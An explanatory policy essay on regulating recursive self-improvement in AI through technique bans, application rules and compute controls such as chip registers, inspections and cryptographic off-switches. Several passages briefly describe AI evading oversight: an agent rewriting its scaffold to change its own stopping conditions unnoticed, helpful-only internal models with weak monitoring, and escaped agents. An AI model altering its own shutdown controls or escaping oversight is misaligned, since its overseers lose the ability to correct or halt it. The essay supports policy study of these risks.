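# Can recursive self-improvement be prevented by banning the technique, or only by regulating applications and compute?

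## What recursive self-improvement is and what a rule could regulate

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI carries out the next round of improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s, but about fifty years later Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, still called it purely theoretical and knew of no working example. AI companies are now starting to pursue it, as Conitzer (2026) observes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* During 2026, legislators in Washington and Sacramento proposed bills to ban, cap or monitor it. Whether such laws could work depends first on what they would apply to, and engineers use "recursive self-improvement" for activities ranging from a hobbyist's script to the entire research programme of a large company.

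### Models, scaffolds and agents

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers inside the model, often many billions of them. Training sets the weights by running the model on a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusting these numbers to improve the outputs. Inference means running the trained model, which normally doesn't change the weights.

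Training and inference both use compute, or computing power, measured in chips or arithmetic operations. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general ability yet reached, takes data centres full of specialised chips. Answering a single question takes far less compute. Some developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Users can also modify these models without restriction, according to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

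A model on its own answers once and stops. To make it do a job, engineers surround it with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and ordinary code. The model and the scaffold together form an agent. The agent works towards a goal by reading the state of its files, picking an action such as running a program, reading the result, and repeating these steps until it meets a stopping condition.

*SIA* (2026) describes a self-improving agent made up of a language model, a fixed text that precedes every call to the model, Python code that carries out the model's requests to open files or run programs, and more code that extracts the final answer. A grader then scores that answer. Only the language model has weights; the rest of the agent, called the scaffold, is text and code that a person or the agent itself could edit. For this reason, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in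 AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, treat changes to the scaffold as the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself.

### Good's argument and three kinds of loop

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and Good expected this to lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

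Good's machine designs other machines, and his argument doesn't require a program to edit its own code. That narrower idea came later, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it through the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Yudkowsky reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, rather than raise its score on some task. Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial.

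Under Yampolskiy's strict test, a system has to become better at improving itself. His example of a program that improves itself repeatedly but fails the test is one that speeds up other programs. When run on its own code, it might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds.

Much current usage is looser. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the term as AI facilitating its own research and development, and a footnote explains that "self" describes only the structure of the process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the process mathematically, treats a whole research organisation as the self-improving system, and that organisation may include human researchers. It is more useful to sort these loops by what changes from one round to the next.

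In the simplest kind, only the scaffold changes. The agent attempts some tasks, and an evaluator scores the results. The evaluator may be a set of software tests, a proof checker or another model. The agent reads the record of its failures, edits its prompts, memory or code, and tries again, keeping the edits that raise the score. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which revises its own orchestration code, the part of a scaffold that coordinates the agent's steps. The weights stay fixed, so the loop involves no training. It can be a small loop, one that a single person can run on a consumer computer.

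*Evolutionary Safety* distinguishes degrees of self-improvement. A chatbot that corrects a draft before showing it improves that draft but keeps nothing for next time. An agent that adds "check the date format" to its standing instructions carries the change into later work. An agent that rewrites how it proposes or judges its own edits goes further, because the new procedure applies to every later edit. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call improvement against a fixed, outside evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for systems that also change the criteria or process of improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the bounded kind.

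Other loops change the weights of a small model. An agent edits the model's training code, runs it, measures the result, keeps or discards the edit, and repeats. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a similar loop. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

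In this exercise, the agent, Claude, speeds up the training code but is itself unchanged. The loop becomes recursive only if the retrained model or a technique discovered in the experiments goes back into the agent. The system in *SIA* does feed its results back, by updating both the agent's scaffold and the weights of the model inside it.

In the laboratory loop, AI does much of a company's research on its next frontier model. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement at this level, as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. According to the company, people wrote all the code until 2023, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, then used agents that edited whole files, and now hand over hours of work to agents that can delegate to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", agents would build and train models themselves. Anthropic wrote in mid-2026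 that it had not reached that stage, although Claude already wrote most of the company's code.

Nearly everything changes in a laboratory loop, since each round ends in a new model with new weights. *From AGI to ASI* lists several things that AI could improve, including model architectures, training algorithms, chip designs, training data and the division of labour among many agents.

*Recursive Criticality* describes such a loop by two main quantities. The gain is the extent to which more capable AI raises the productivity of further AI research. The delay is the time before an improvement increases research ability. An agent that edits its own instructions can use them a minute later, while a laboratory must first train and test a new model. The paper also distinguishes how far a loop has closed from how many people work in it. A loop can be largely closed with many people still working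 in it if the company checks and adopts its AI's contributions efficiently, while a fully automated process whose outputs keep failing their tests has hardly closed at all.

All of these loops are called recursive self-improvement. Conitzer's definition, an AI system that creates a better AI system, which then creates a better one again, fits the laboratory case. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines the term as a process in which a system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications, and uses the revised system from then on, which fits an agent with an editable scaffold. People who say that recursive self-improvement runs on a laptop and people who say that it needs a data centre may therefore both be right, because they are describing different loops.

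### Where a rule can attach

A technique rule forbids or licenses self-improvement itself, whatever its purpose. The clearest example is the Human Control Over AI Act, which the California congressman Ro Khanna announced in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reported from a summary that the act would outlaw recursively self-improving models and any model that by itself alters its central goals or the controls meant to contain it and shut it down. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity.

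A government can also measure the activity without forbidding it. Rep. Whitesides's office announced a bill that would do this, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The bill would direct a federal testing centre to track how well AI systems research and develop later models. Federal evaluators could request companies' internal figures, including estimates of the work that AI completes without human review.

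Other rules regulate inputs. A compute rule controls chips and data-centre time to govern who may own or use large amounts of computing power, and how much. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises a blunt version, a bill that would prohibit the construction of new AI data centres. Access to a strong model is also an input, and a government can restrict it without regulating hardware. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the US Commerce Department used its export-control powers to limit access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities.

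A bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would regulate an activity by limiting one of its inputs. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest AI companies may devote to recursive self-improvement. Those companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models. The bill's author said it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, and a state office would review the limits every quarter.

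A research restriction would regulate knowledge by forbidding people to do or publish research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to build. It would cover a paper on a training method that needs half as many chips, and it might cover the source code of a self-improving agent. It would apply before anyone had run a self-improvement loop.

An application rule governs what people do with AI or assigns liability for the harm that follows. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports regulating dangerous applications and advancing the underlying technology as quickly as possible. A bill can combine application rules with the other kinds. Khanna's bill, for example, would also require AI companies to carry extensive liability insurance before they release a model.

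A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar fits none of these headings well. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one capable of disempowering humanity. The ban would depend on what the finished system can do, regardless of how it was built.

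### An agent on a laptop

Suppose a woman sets up an agent to sort her email and leaves it running on her laptop overnight. The agent sorts fifty old messages and compares its choices with the ones she made at the time. It then writes a new version of its own instructions that might have avoided the mistakes, and tries it on the same messages. If the new version matches more of her choices, the agent keeps it; otherwise it goes back to the old one. By morning it has tried thirty versions without changing the model's weights.

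A laptop running an AI agent may do very little of the computing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI agents that have escaped control, points out that an agent that calls a model over the internet needs only a consumer laptop and a connection. An agent that runs its own copy of the weights needs enough local computing power to run the model.

Whether a technique rule covers her agent depends on the wording. The definition in *From Existing Methods* covers it because the agent modifies itself, keeps the changes and runs on them, but Anthropic's definition does not, because the process produces no successor model. The published summary of Khanna's bill refers to "models" that self-improve, and a court would have to decide whether a model includes the instructions around it. The summary's wording on shutdown controls could also matter. Chen and colleagues count stopping rules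 as part of the scaffold, so an agent allowed to rewrite its whole scaffold could change its stopping conditions, perhaps without its owner noticing.

A compute rule would not cover the laptop, which has far fewer chips than such a rule targets. A restriction on access to strong models could still affect her if the agent calls a company's model over the internet, because the company can refuse the calls. If she has already downloaded an open-weight model, no company can block her from using it.

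A research restriction would probably not apply to her as long as she kept the results to herself, though a strict one might treat the night's work as research. It would be more likely to apply if she posted the agent's code online, and it might have stopped the people who published the method she copied. Under an application rule, the rewriting would not matter. Sorting her own email is lawful, even with an agent that has edited its own instructions thirty times. If the agent had spent the night breaking into other people's accounts, the offence would be the same with or without the loop.

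A rule on recursive self-improvement could target applications, compute, or the technique itself. Application rules would hold people responsible for what they do with AI, without restricting the technique. Compute rules would control who can assemble the computing power that large-scale AI development uses. Technique rules would forbid or license self-improvement itself, whatever its purpose.

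## The case for regulating applications

One case for regulating applications starts from a problem of enforcement. Anyone with a laptop can run a small self-improvement loop, so a government that banned the technique would have to watch everyone's computer. It should therefore regulate what people do with AI, and who holds large amounts of compute, and leave the technique alone. The argument is easier to test in steps:

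1. A self-modifying loop needs only a model, some prompts and permission to run code.
2. Ordinary computers supply all of these.
3. A ban binds people only where the authorities can detect breaches.
4. To detect breaches of this ban, the authorities would have to see what private computers are running.
5. A ban on recursive self-improvement therefore needs pervasive surveillance, or else it goes unenforced.

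The list of ingredients omits only the evaluator, which Schmid calls "a ruler it doesn't control" in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. The evaluator can also run on a laptop, as it did for the email-sorting agent.

However, a ban might not cover such a loop, depending on how the ban is worded. In replies to the LessWrong post *It's not that hard to build recursively self-improving AI*, commenters argued that rewriting a prompt does not improve the model, and that they would expect it to produce steady gains rather than accelerating ones. A legislature that agreed could exclude laptop loops from its definition, so enforcing the ban would not require policing laptops.

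The claim about detection is a little too strong. Police learn of many offences without surveillance, through informants, seized machines and people who describe their work online. Some people also obey a law because it is the law. But a hobbyist who runs a loop overnight and tells nobody leaves very little for an investigator to find, so for small loops the argument seems right as far as step 5.

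Step 5 concerns only bans on the technique. The argument needs two more premises to conclude that governments can regulate only applications and compute. The first is that application and compute rules do not require the same surveillance, and the second is that a ban that misses small loops is not worth having.

Application rules only sometimes avoid the surveillance problem. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company can report it to the police. But a person who uses an open-weight model at home to design a pathogen is as hard to detect as a hobbyist who breaks a ban on self-improvement loops.

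The case for regulating applications depends mostly on the claim that a ban must catch small loops. That claim holds only if a loop run on a laptop is about as dangerous as one run in a laboratory, or soon will be. If the danger comes from a few companies, a ban that bound only those companies would still be useful, however many hobbyists ignored it. Some supporters of a ban accept that dangerous laptop loops would be a serious problem for their position. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that if consumer hardware could ever train powerful AI, preventive measures would have to become onerous and would fail sooner. It concludes that governments should stop research into more efficient algorithms before that happens, so a worry about laptops can lead to a research restriction as well as to application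 rules.

### Koonin's version

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues that governments can regulate the use of AI but cannot stop its development. He says they already regulate its use in areas such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. Inspectors trying to stop development, he argues, would have nothing to inspect. "A bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory," he writes. Researchers publish their methods, anyone can buy or rent the chips, and people can copy a model's weights in seconds.

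Koonin adds two political reasons. Countries would abandon an agreement to restrain AI once it deprived them of a military advantage. And so many people gain from better AI, including cancer doctors, farmers and teachers, that no government could hold development back for long. Regulating particular uses avoids much of this opposition because it doesn't restrict the beneficial ones.

He writes about AI development in general, not self-improvement specifically. The lone developer he imagines also rents computing power with a credit card, so he is as doubtful about compute rules as about bans. He argues that a rented cluster training a large model looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. His reasoning therefore supports the laptop argument's case for regulating applications but undercuts its claim that compute rules would work.

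Koonin would still require frontier companies in the United States to keep records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect those records. He also sees merit in letting supervisors demand changes before a problem becomes a public crisis. He accepts that a company could respond by moving abroad.

### What application rules would contain

The simplest way to regulate applications is through liability. If an agent breaks into a hospital's records, the hospital can sue whoever ran the agent, and perhaps the company that built it. It would make no difference whether the agent had edited itself, much as the law punishes online fraud without licensing the internet protocols used to commit it.

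Some opponents of Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill rely on a similar principle. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do, even if they have harmed nobody. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, which is one of the traits the bill would prohibit. Schlangen infers that the bill would outlaw models that the leading companies have already built.

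Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and it deters a company only if the company expects to survive and pay. Representative Khanna's bill would require insurance, which covers damages that a company could not afford but does much less for a disaster too large for any insurer to cover.

A licence to deploy takes effect earlier, because the developer must satisfy a regulator before releasing a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a deal between the United States and China that includes something similar. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the deal would require tests before release for risks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). Koonin expects little from such tests, because the risks are so varied, one model has so many uses, and the technology changes so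 quickly. The US government has also resisted compulsory licensing. According to Koonin, an executive order of June 2026 lets companies voluntarily share models with federal evaluators, but expressly rules out its use as authority for mandatory licences.

The remaining kind of application rule attaches duties to particular dangerous uses. Koonin's model is the screening of DNA orders. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist firms, and governments could require those firms to check each order against a database of dangerous sequences. The check would apply however the customer had designed the sequence, giving the authorities a chance to catch someone with a pathogen design on a home computer. However, Koonin warns that AI can help people design new sequences that existing databases might not recognise.

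He suggests international agreements on a few other uses, including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and attacks on the systems that command nuclear forces. Ordinary hacking has fewer checkpoints, because an attacker with an open-weight model and an internet connection doesn't have to order anything from a supplier.

### The danger before release

Like ordinary product law, all these rules mostly take effect when a product reaches customers or harms somebody. A self-improvement loop inside a laboratory runs before then. Suppose a company uses model A to build model B, uses B to build C, and then applies for a licence to release C. The regulator sees only C, but A and B may have spent months writing the company's code and launching its training runs, and any flaw they passed on is already in C.

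Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that the danger lies in OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to hand over as much of their research as possible to AI. She expects the human role to shrink rapidly over two years, until researchers mostly read reports that AI systems have written about their own experiments. She doubts that there are enough people to monitor so many AI researchers. The shift is already visible in how companies use their compute. Piper cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

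Internal models also tend to have fewer safeguards than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. They may let these systems read private code and start training runs, which no outside customer could do. Companies have also used models internally for some time before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI used for six months before its release. It also cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. That may be long enough for an agent that can revise its own scaffold within minutes to go through many rounds of changes.

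Supporters of application rules can reasonably reply that using AI for AI research is itself an application. Amodei's proposed deal would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, which LawAI defines as the use of AI to automate AI development. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a blunter rule on internal use in a thread that Willison (2026) quoted. He argued that a company that has the best model and wants a slowdown should prevent its own staff from using that model. Howard himself opposes slowing self-improvement and would rather open it up to everyone.

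A more detailed scheme comes from China. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on a business news site, criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for concentrating on what models can do and paying too little attention to the loop itself. It proposes requirements that rise with the share of the research that AI carries out:

| AI's part in the research | Requirement |
|---|---|
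| Ordinary assistance | No extra limits |
| Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
| Proposing hypotheses and changing a system's structure | Restrict its resources and permissions; outside tests |
| Carrying out most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audit |
| Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; any experiment needs the highest security and joint international evaluation |

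Developers would also carry liability insurance to match their level, and people would have to approve every major change. The scheme would separate the stages of the self-improvement loop so that no single system could run all of them.

Regulators can enforce application rules on companies without watching private computers, by demanding logs from a handful of large firms, interviewing their staff and fining them. But requiring a licence for AI that carries out most AI research amounts to regulating self-improvement, even if the requirement is written as a rule on use. Anyone who defends application rules in this way accepts that governments can regulate the technique, at least inside companies.

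The laptop argument still has force against part of this scheme. The email-sorting agent optimises itself automatically towards a fixed goal, so under the second row of the table its owner would have to isolate it and keep logs. Enforcing this rule on private individuals would raise the same surveillance problem as a ban, so a workable version would have to exempt them.

### How far existing rules reach internal use

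Some rules on internal use exist, but they mostly require companies to assess and report risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Kwon and Casper found the two laws' provisions on internal use nearly identical. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter.

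Neither act defines "extensively", and the developer decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it might be far more capable, but if the company had classed each adjustment as minor, it would not have had to make a new disclosure. The quarterly summary would come later, but without the test data a regulator would need to check it.

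The two states differ in how they might learn that something has gone wrong. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days, though both require a report within a day if lives are at imminent risk. Unlike California, New York makes large developers register with the state. California protects employees who report dangers. This protection may matter more for internal systems, because outsiders have no other way to see them.

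None of these provisions limits how much research a company may hand over to AI. The California bill of December 2026 would cap the share of computing power that the largest companies devote to self-improvement, which would be a new kind of rule for the state.

A federal proposal from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap. It would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they comply with a federal evaluation programme, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. Officials could demand the code and weights of an internal model, but only if they knew which company to ask. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a very capable system internally for years, in breach of the act, without the government finding out.

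The European Union's AI Act does not clearly say whether it covers internal use, so the answer there depends on how courts read it. Pistillo still called the question open in May 2026. The act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". It covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. But one of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. A model needs tools, code and compute to automate research, so in practice it will nearly always be part of a system. Pistillo therefore thinks the act could well apply. It could also reach an American company whose European staff use research produced by an internal system in the United States.

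A company could argue that the act's duties do not apply to it. The act excludes systems that developers build and use solely for scientific research, although Kwon and Casper doubt that work on the next commercial model would qualify. The same recital lifts the duties on a model that its developer uses for "purely internal processes", if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company might say that its research agents meet these conditions, but a regulator could answer that the company's next product depends on those agents.

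The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how signatories can comply with the AI Act, explicitly lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must report how they use a model to develop other models, and they may continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. This condition for stopping makes the code stricter on paper than the American state laws, but signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Kwon and Casper add that the detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market, so for a purely internal model regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's procedures.

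The companies' own safety policies deal with automated research most directly. Pistillo quotes the 2025 versions. OpenAI committed to evaluating whether a system could accelerate AI research, including by increasing its own capability. Anthropic set one threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher and another at causing "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Google set one at AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and another at fully automating, at a comparable cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI.

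Words like "dramatic" and "substantially" leave the companies a lot of room for interpretation. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a doubling in the pace of improvement is dramatic. Reason reports a METR estimate from November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

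Kwon and Casper suggest that lawmakers define internal use by what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This test would target risk directly, but regulators would depend on companies to describe their own systems honestly. They also discuss an alternative in which a company's legal duties begin once the total compute it uses to run a model passes a set threshold. That rule would be harder to evade, though compute may be a poor guide to risk.

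## The case for regulating access to compute

One argument for regulating compute is that officials can count chips, but not ideas or copies of a program. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, is the standard statement of this argument. It compares compute with data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. A large stock of AI chips is easier to detect than either, because it fills a very big building and uses a lot of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, but nobody can withdraw an algorithm once it is public. Inspectors can measure how much compute someone has. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

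The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes several of the same points and adds that inspectors can examine the connections between chips. The connections matter because the chips that train a large model must constantly exchange results, so the same number of chips scattered across a thousand offices would be much less useful.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to control because manufacturers can build locks into them. Many phones already have locks that block unapproved operating systems and make the phone useless to a thief.

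Supporters of compute rules mostly accept Koonin's point that outsiders can't tell what a cluster is computing, so they propose on-site inspectors and checks on the machines.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed proposal of this kind, *AI 2040*. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group calls this course "Plan A". Scott Alexander, a blogger who supports it, lists its rules for chips in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

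The rules require the factory that makes a chip, the customer who buys it, such as Google, and the data centre that houses it to register with the government and accept inspections. The customer needs further permission to resell the chip, and the data centre passes inspection only if it is very secure against cyberattack. If a factory reports selling 10,000 chips to a company whose data centre holds only 9,000, inspectors can ask where the other thousand went without knowing what any of the chips were computing.

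A data centre that trains AI must also enter basic facts about its work, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. Someone must be able to prove that the data centre is running the code its operator claims, because otherwise a company could report a small training run and carry out a large one.

Under the last rule, the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either China or the United States halt them at any time. Alexander notes that this technology may not be ready soon enough, in which case the data centres would need cruder kill switches.

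Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes how a chip could enforce such a halt. Each chip would contain thousands of independent "security blocks" that check whether it has a valid licence to run. A block generates a random number, and the authority issues a licence for that number, signed with a secret key. The block can verify the signature but can't forge one. An owner couldn't reuse an old licence, because the block would have since generated a different number. To stop the chip, the authority stops issuing licences for it. The large number of blocks is meant to protect against owners who open the chip and tamper with it.

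Hardware like this takes years to develop and install. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) expected development to take 18 months to four years, and expected about four more years to pass before enough data centres had the new chips. Until then, governments would have to rely mainly on registers and inspections, and some chips would be missing from the registers from the start. Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

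The AI Futures Project calls the standoff it wants "mutually assured compute destruction", because each side could destroy the other's compute only by accepting the loss of its own. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that this is only half a deal, with plenty of detail on making compute visible and on the stalemate but no procedures for making decisions. Two governments can use chip registers to learn that a laboratory is training a very large model, but they still need a way to agree on whether the laboratory should stop.

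Under Plan A, according to Alexander, the United States and China would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, though nobody would search private computers for old ones. A small self-improvement loop depends heavily on the model it uses, so this rule would hold back loops run on laptops without policing laptops. Companies would still have to publish their research, which would let any other company with similar compute build a comparable model.

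### Caps on training, inference and ownership

Aguirre proposes numerical limits that governments could adjust. No model's output could depend on more than 10^27 arithmetic operations in total, most of them from training, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 operations a second. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 operations or 10^18 a second, at first with quarterly good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic proof.

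The cap on total operations limits how much computation goes into making a model, and so, roughly, how capable it can be. The rate limit constrains how much computation a finished system can do in a day. Without it, a company that stayed under the training cap could run an enormous number of copies of its model at once, or run it far faster than people can follow. Aguirre therefore applies the rate limit to a whole system of connected models and software.

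Nvidia's H100 chip, which Alexander prices at $40,000, performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the rate limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s running at full speed. Those chips would reach the cap on total operations in just under four months.

Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the hardware. A chip could carry a list of other chips it may connect to, which would stop an owner from secretly joining several small clusters into a large one. It could also count its operations and stop at an agreed number until a regulator allowed more. During training, chips could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute used to make a model. Aguirre concedes that the caps on compute might have to fall as algorithms improve, or might stop mattering.

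Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would set a much lower limit. On the website for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Eight H100s would need about 4,000 years to perform 10^27 operations, so this limit is far below Aguirre's cap.

They deliberately set the limit low because, in their view, everyone dies if it is too high, whereas a few people make less progress on interesting projects if it is too low. They therefore see little point in working out exactly how large a data centre can safely be. They also note that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so almost no hobbyists could afford to exceed the limit. The argument is only as strong as the belief that setting the limit too high would be fatal. Someone who considers that unlikely would care more about the burden on universities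 and small companies, many of which could want a ninth chip.

The word "unmonitored" is important here because it allows larger clusters under supervision. Monitoring could also address the case of Koonin's lone developer, who rents computing power with a credit card. The company she rents from owns the chips, and a government can require it to identify her and limit what she runs.

Aguirre, Yudkowsky and Soares don't think chip limits are enough. Aguirre would also forbid AI that can improve itself autonomously, which is a rule against a technique. Yudkowsky and Soares would add their ban on research into more efficient algorithms. Plan A conflicts with that ban because it would require companies to publish the discoveries that Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent.

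### Current US rules on chip sales

The United States already regulates access to AI chips, mainly by restricting exports. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes checks on a chip's location, its user and its use. A company might pass the location and user checks and still use its chips for something its licence prohibits.

In January 2026 the Trump administration attached several such checks to the sale of certain chips to China. By Alexander's account, chipmakers must verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and show that those customers verify the identities of their own customers. They must also certify the physical security around the chips, and a third-party laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than reported. Buyers may not disclose the weights of AI trained on the chips without informing the US government. Alexander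 argues that these conditions go a substantial part of the way to Plan A.

The conditions apply only to exports, however. An American company that buys chips for an American data centre is not selling anything to China, so the conditions do not restrict its self-improvement loop.

The policy also let more chips into China. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), some researchers estimate that it would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s, a more powerful version of the H100. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year. A government that wants to slow self-improvement abroad would probably see those sales as a setback, even if it checked the buyers thoroughly.

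Smugglers had already weakened the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Chips evidently aren't bulky or conspicuous enough for export law alone to keep track of them. But the estimate covers many shipments and buyers, so it doesn't show that anyone could secretly gather several hundred thousand chips in one place.

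Better tracking of chips could help. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia intends to require location checks from "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Nvidia has given no starting date, and researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. Physical inspection can establish that, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that governments could start it immediately if they had access to the data centres.

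American policy on chip controls is still unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by Rhodium Group in December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds treat recursive self-improvement as central to the debate over these controls. They describe a choice between bargaining with China over chips and enforcing the controls strictly, and they expect something in between.

### How limits on chips slow self-improvement

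A rule on chips can restrict self-improvement without mentioning it. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, described the plan as a verified deal "to ban runaway intelligence explosions". Its chip rules serve that aim because a laboratory's self-improvement loop needs chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. Each AI researcher is a copy of a model and occupies chips while it works, and testing its ideas usually means training other models.

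Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and each AI researcher needs four to run. With 40,000 chips, the laboratory can run 10,000 researchers, which leaves 60,000 chips for their experiments. If a regulator limits the laboratory to 10,000 chips, the same split gives it 1,000 researchers and 6,000 chips for experiments. The smaller team will test its ideas more slowly, even if they are equally good, and it can't run an experiment that needs 20,000 chips at once.

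A fixed stock of chips slows recursive self-improvement but doesn't limit what it can eventually produce. If the AI researchers find a way to run their own model on two chips instead of four, the laboratory can run twice as many of them without buying more chips.

### A loop inside a licensed data centre

A company can register its chips, buy them legally, pass its inspections and report its training runs, and still have its AI agents design their successor. The companies closest to automating their own research are also the most likely to qualify for a licence. A rule that decides only who may hold large amounts of compute does little to restrain them, so its supporters have to add rules about what licensed companies do with their chips.

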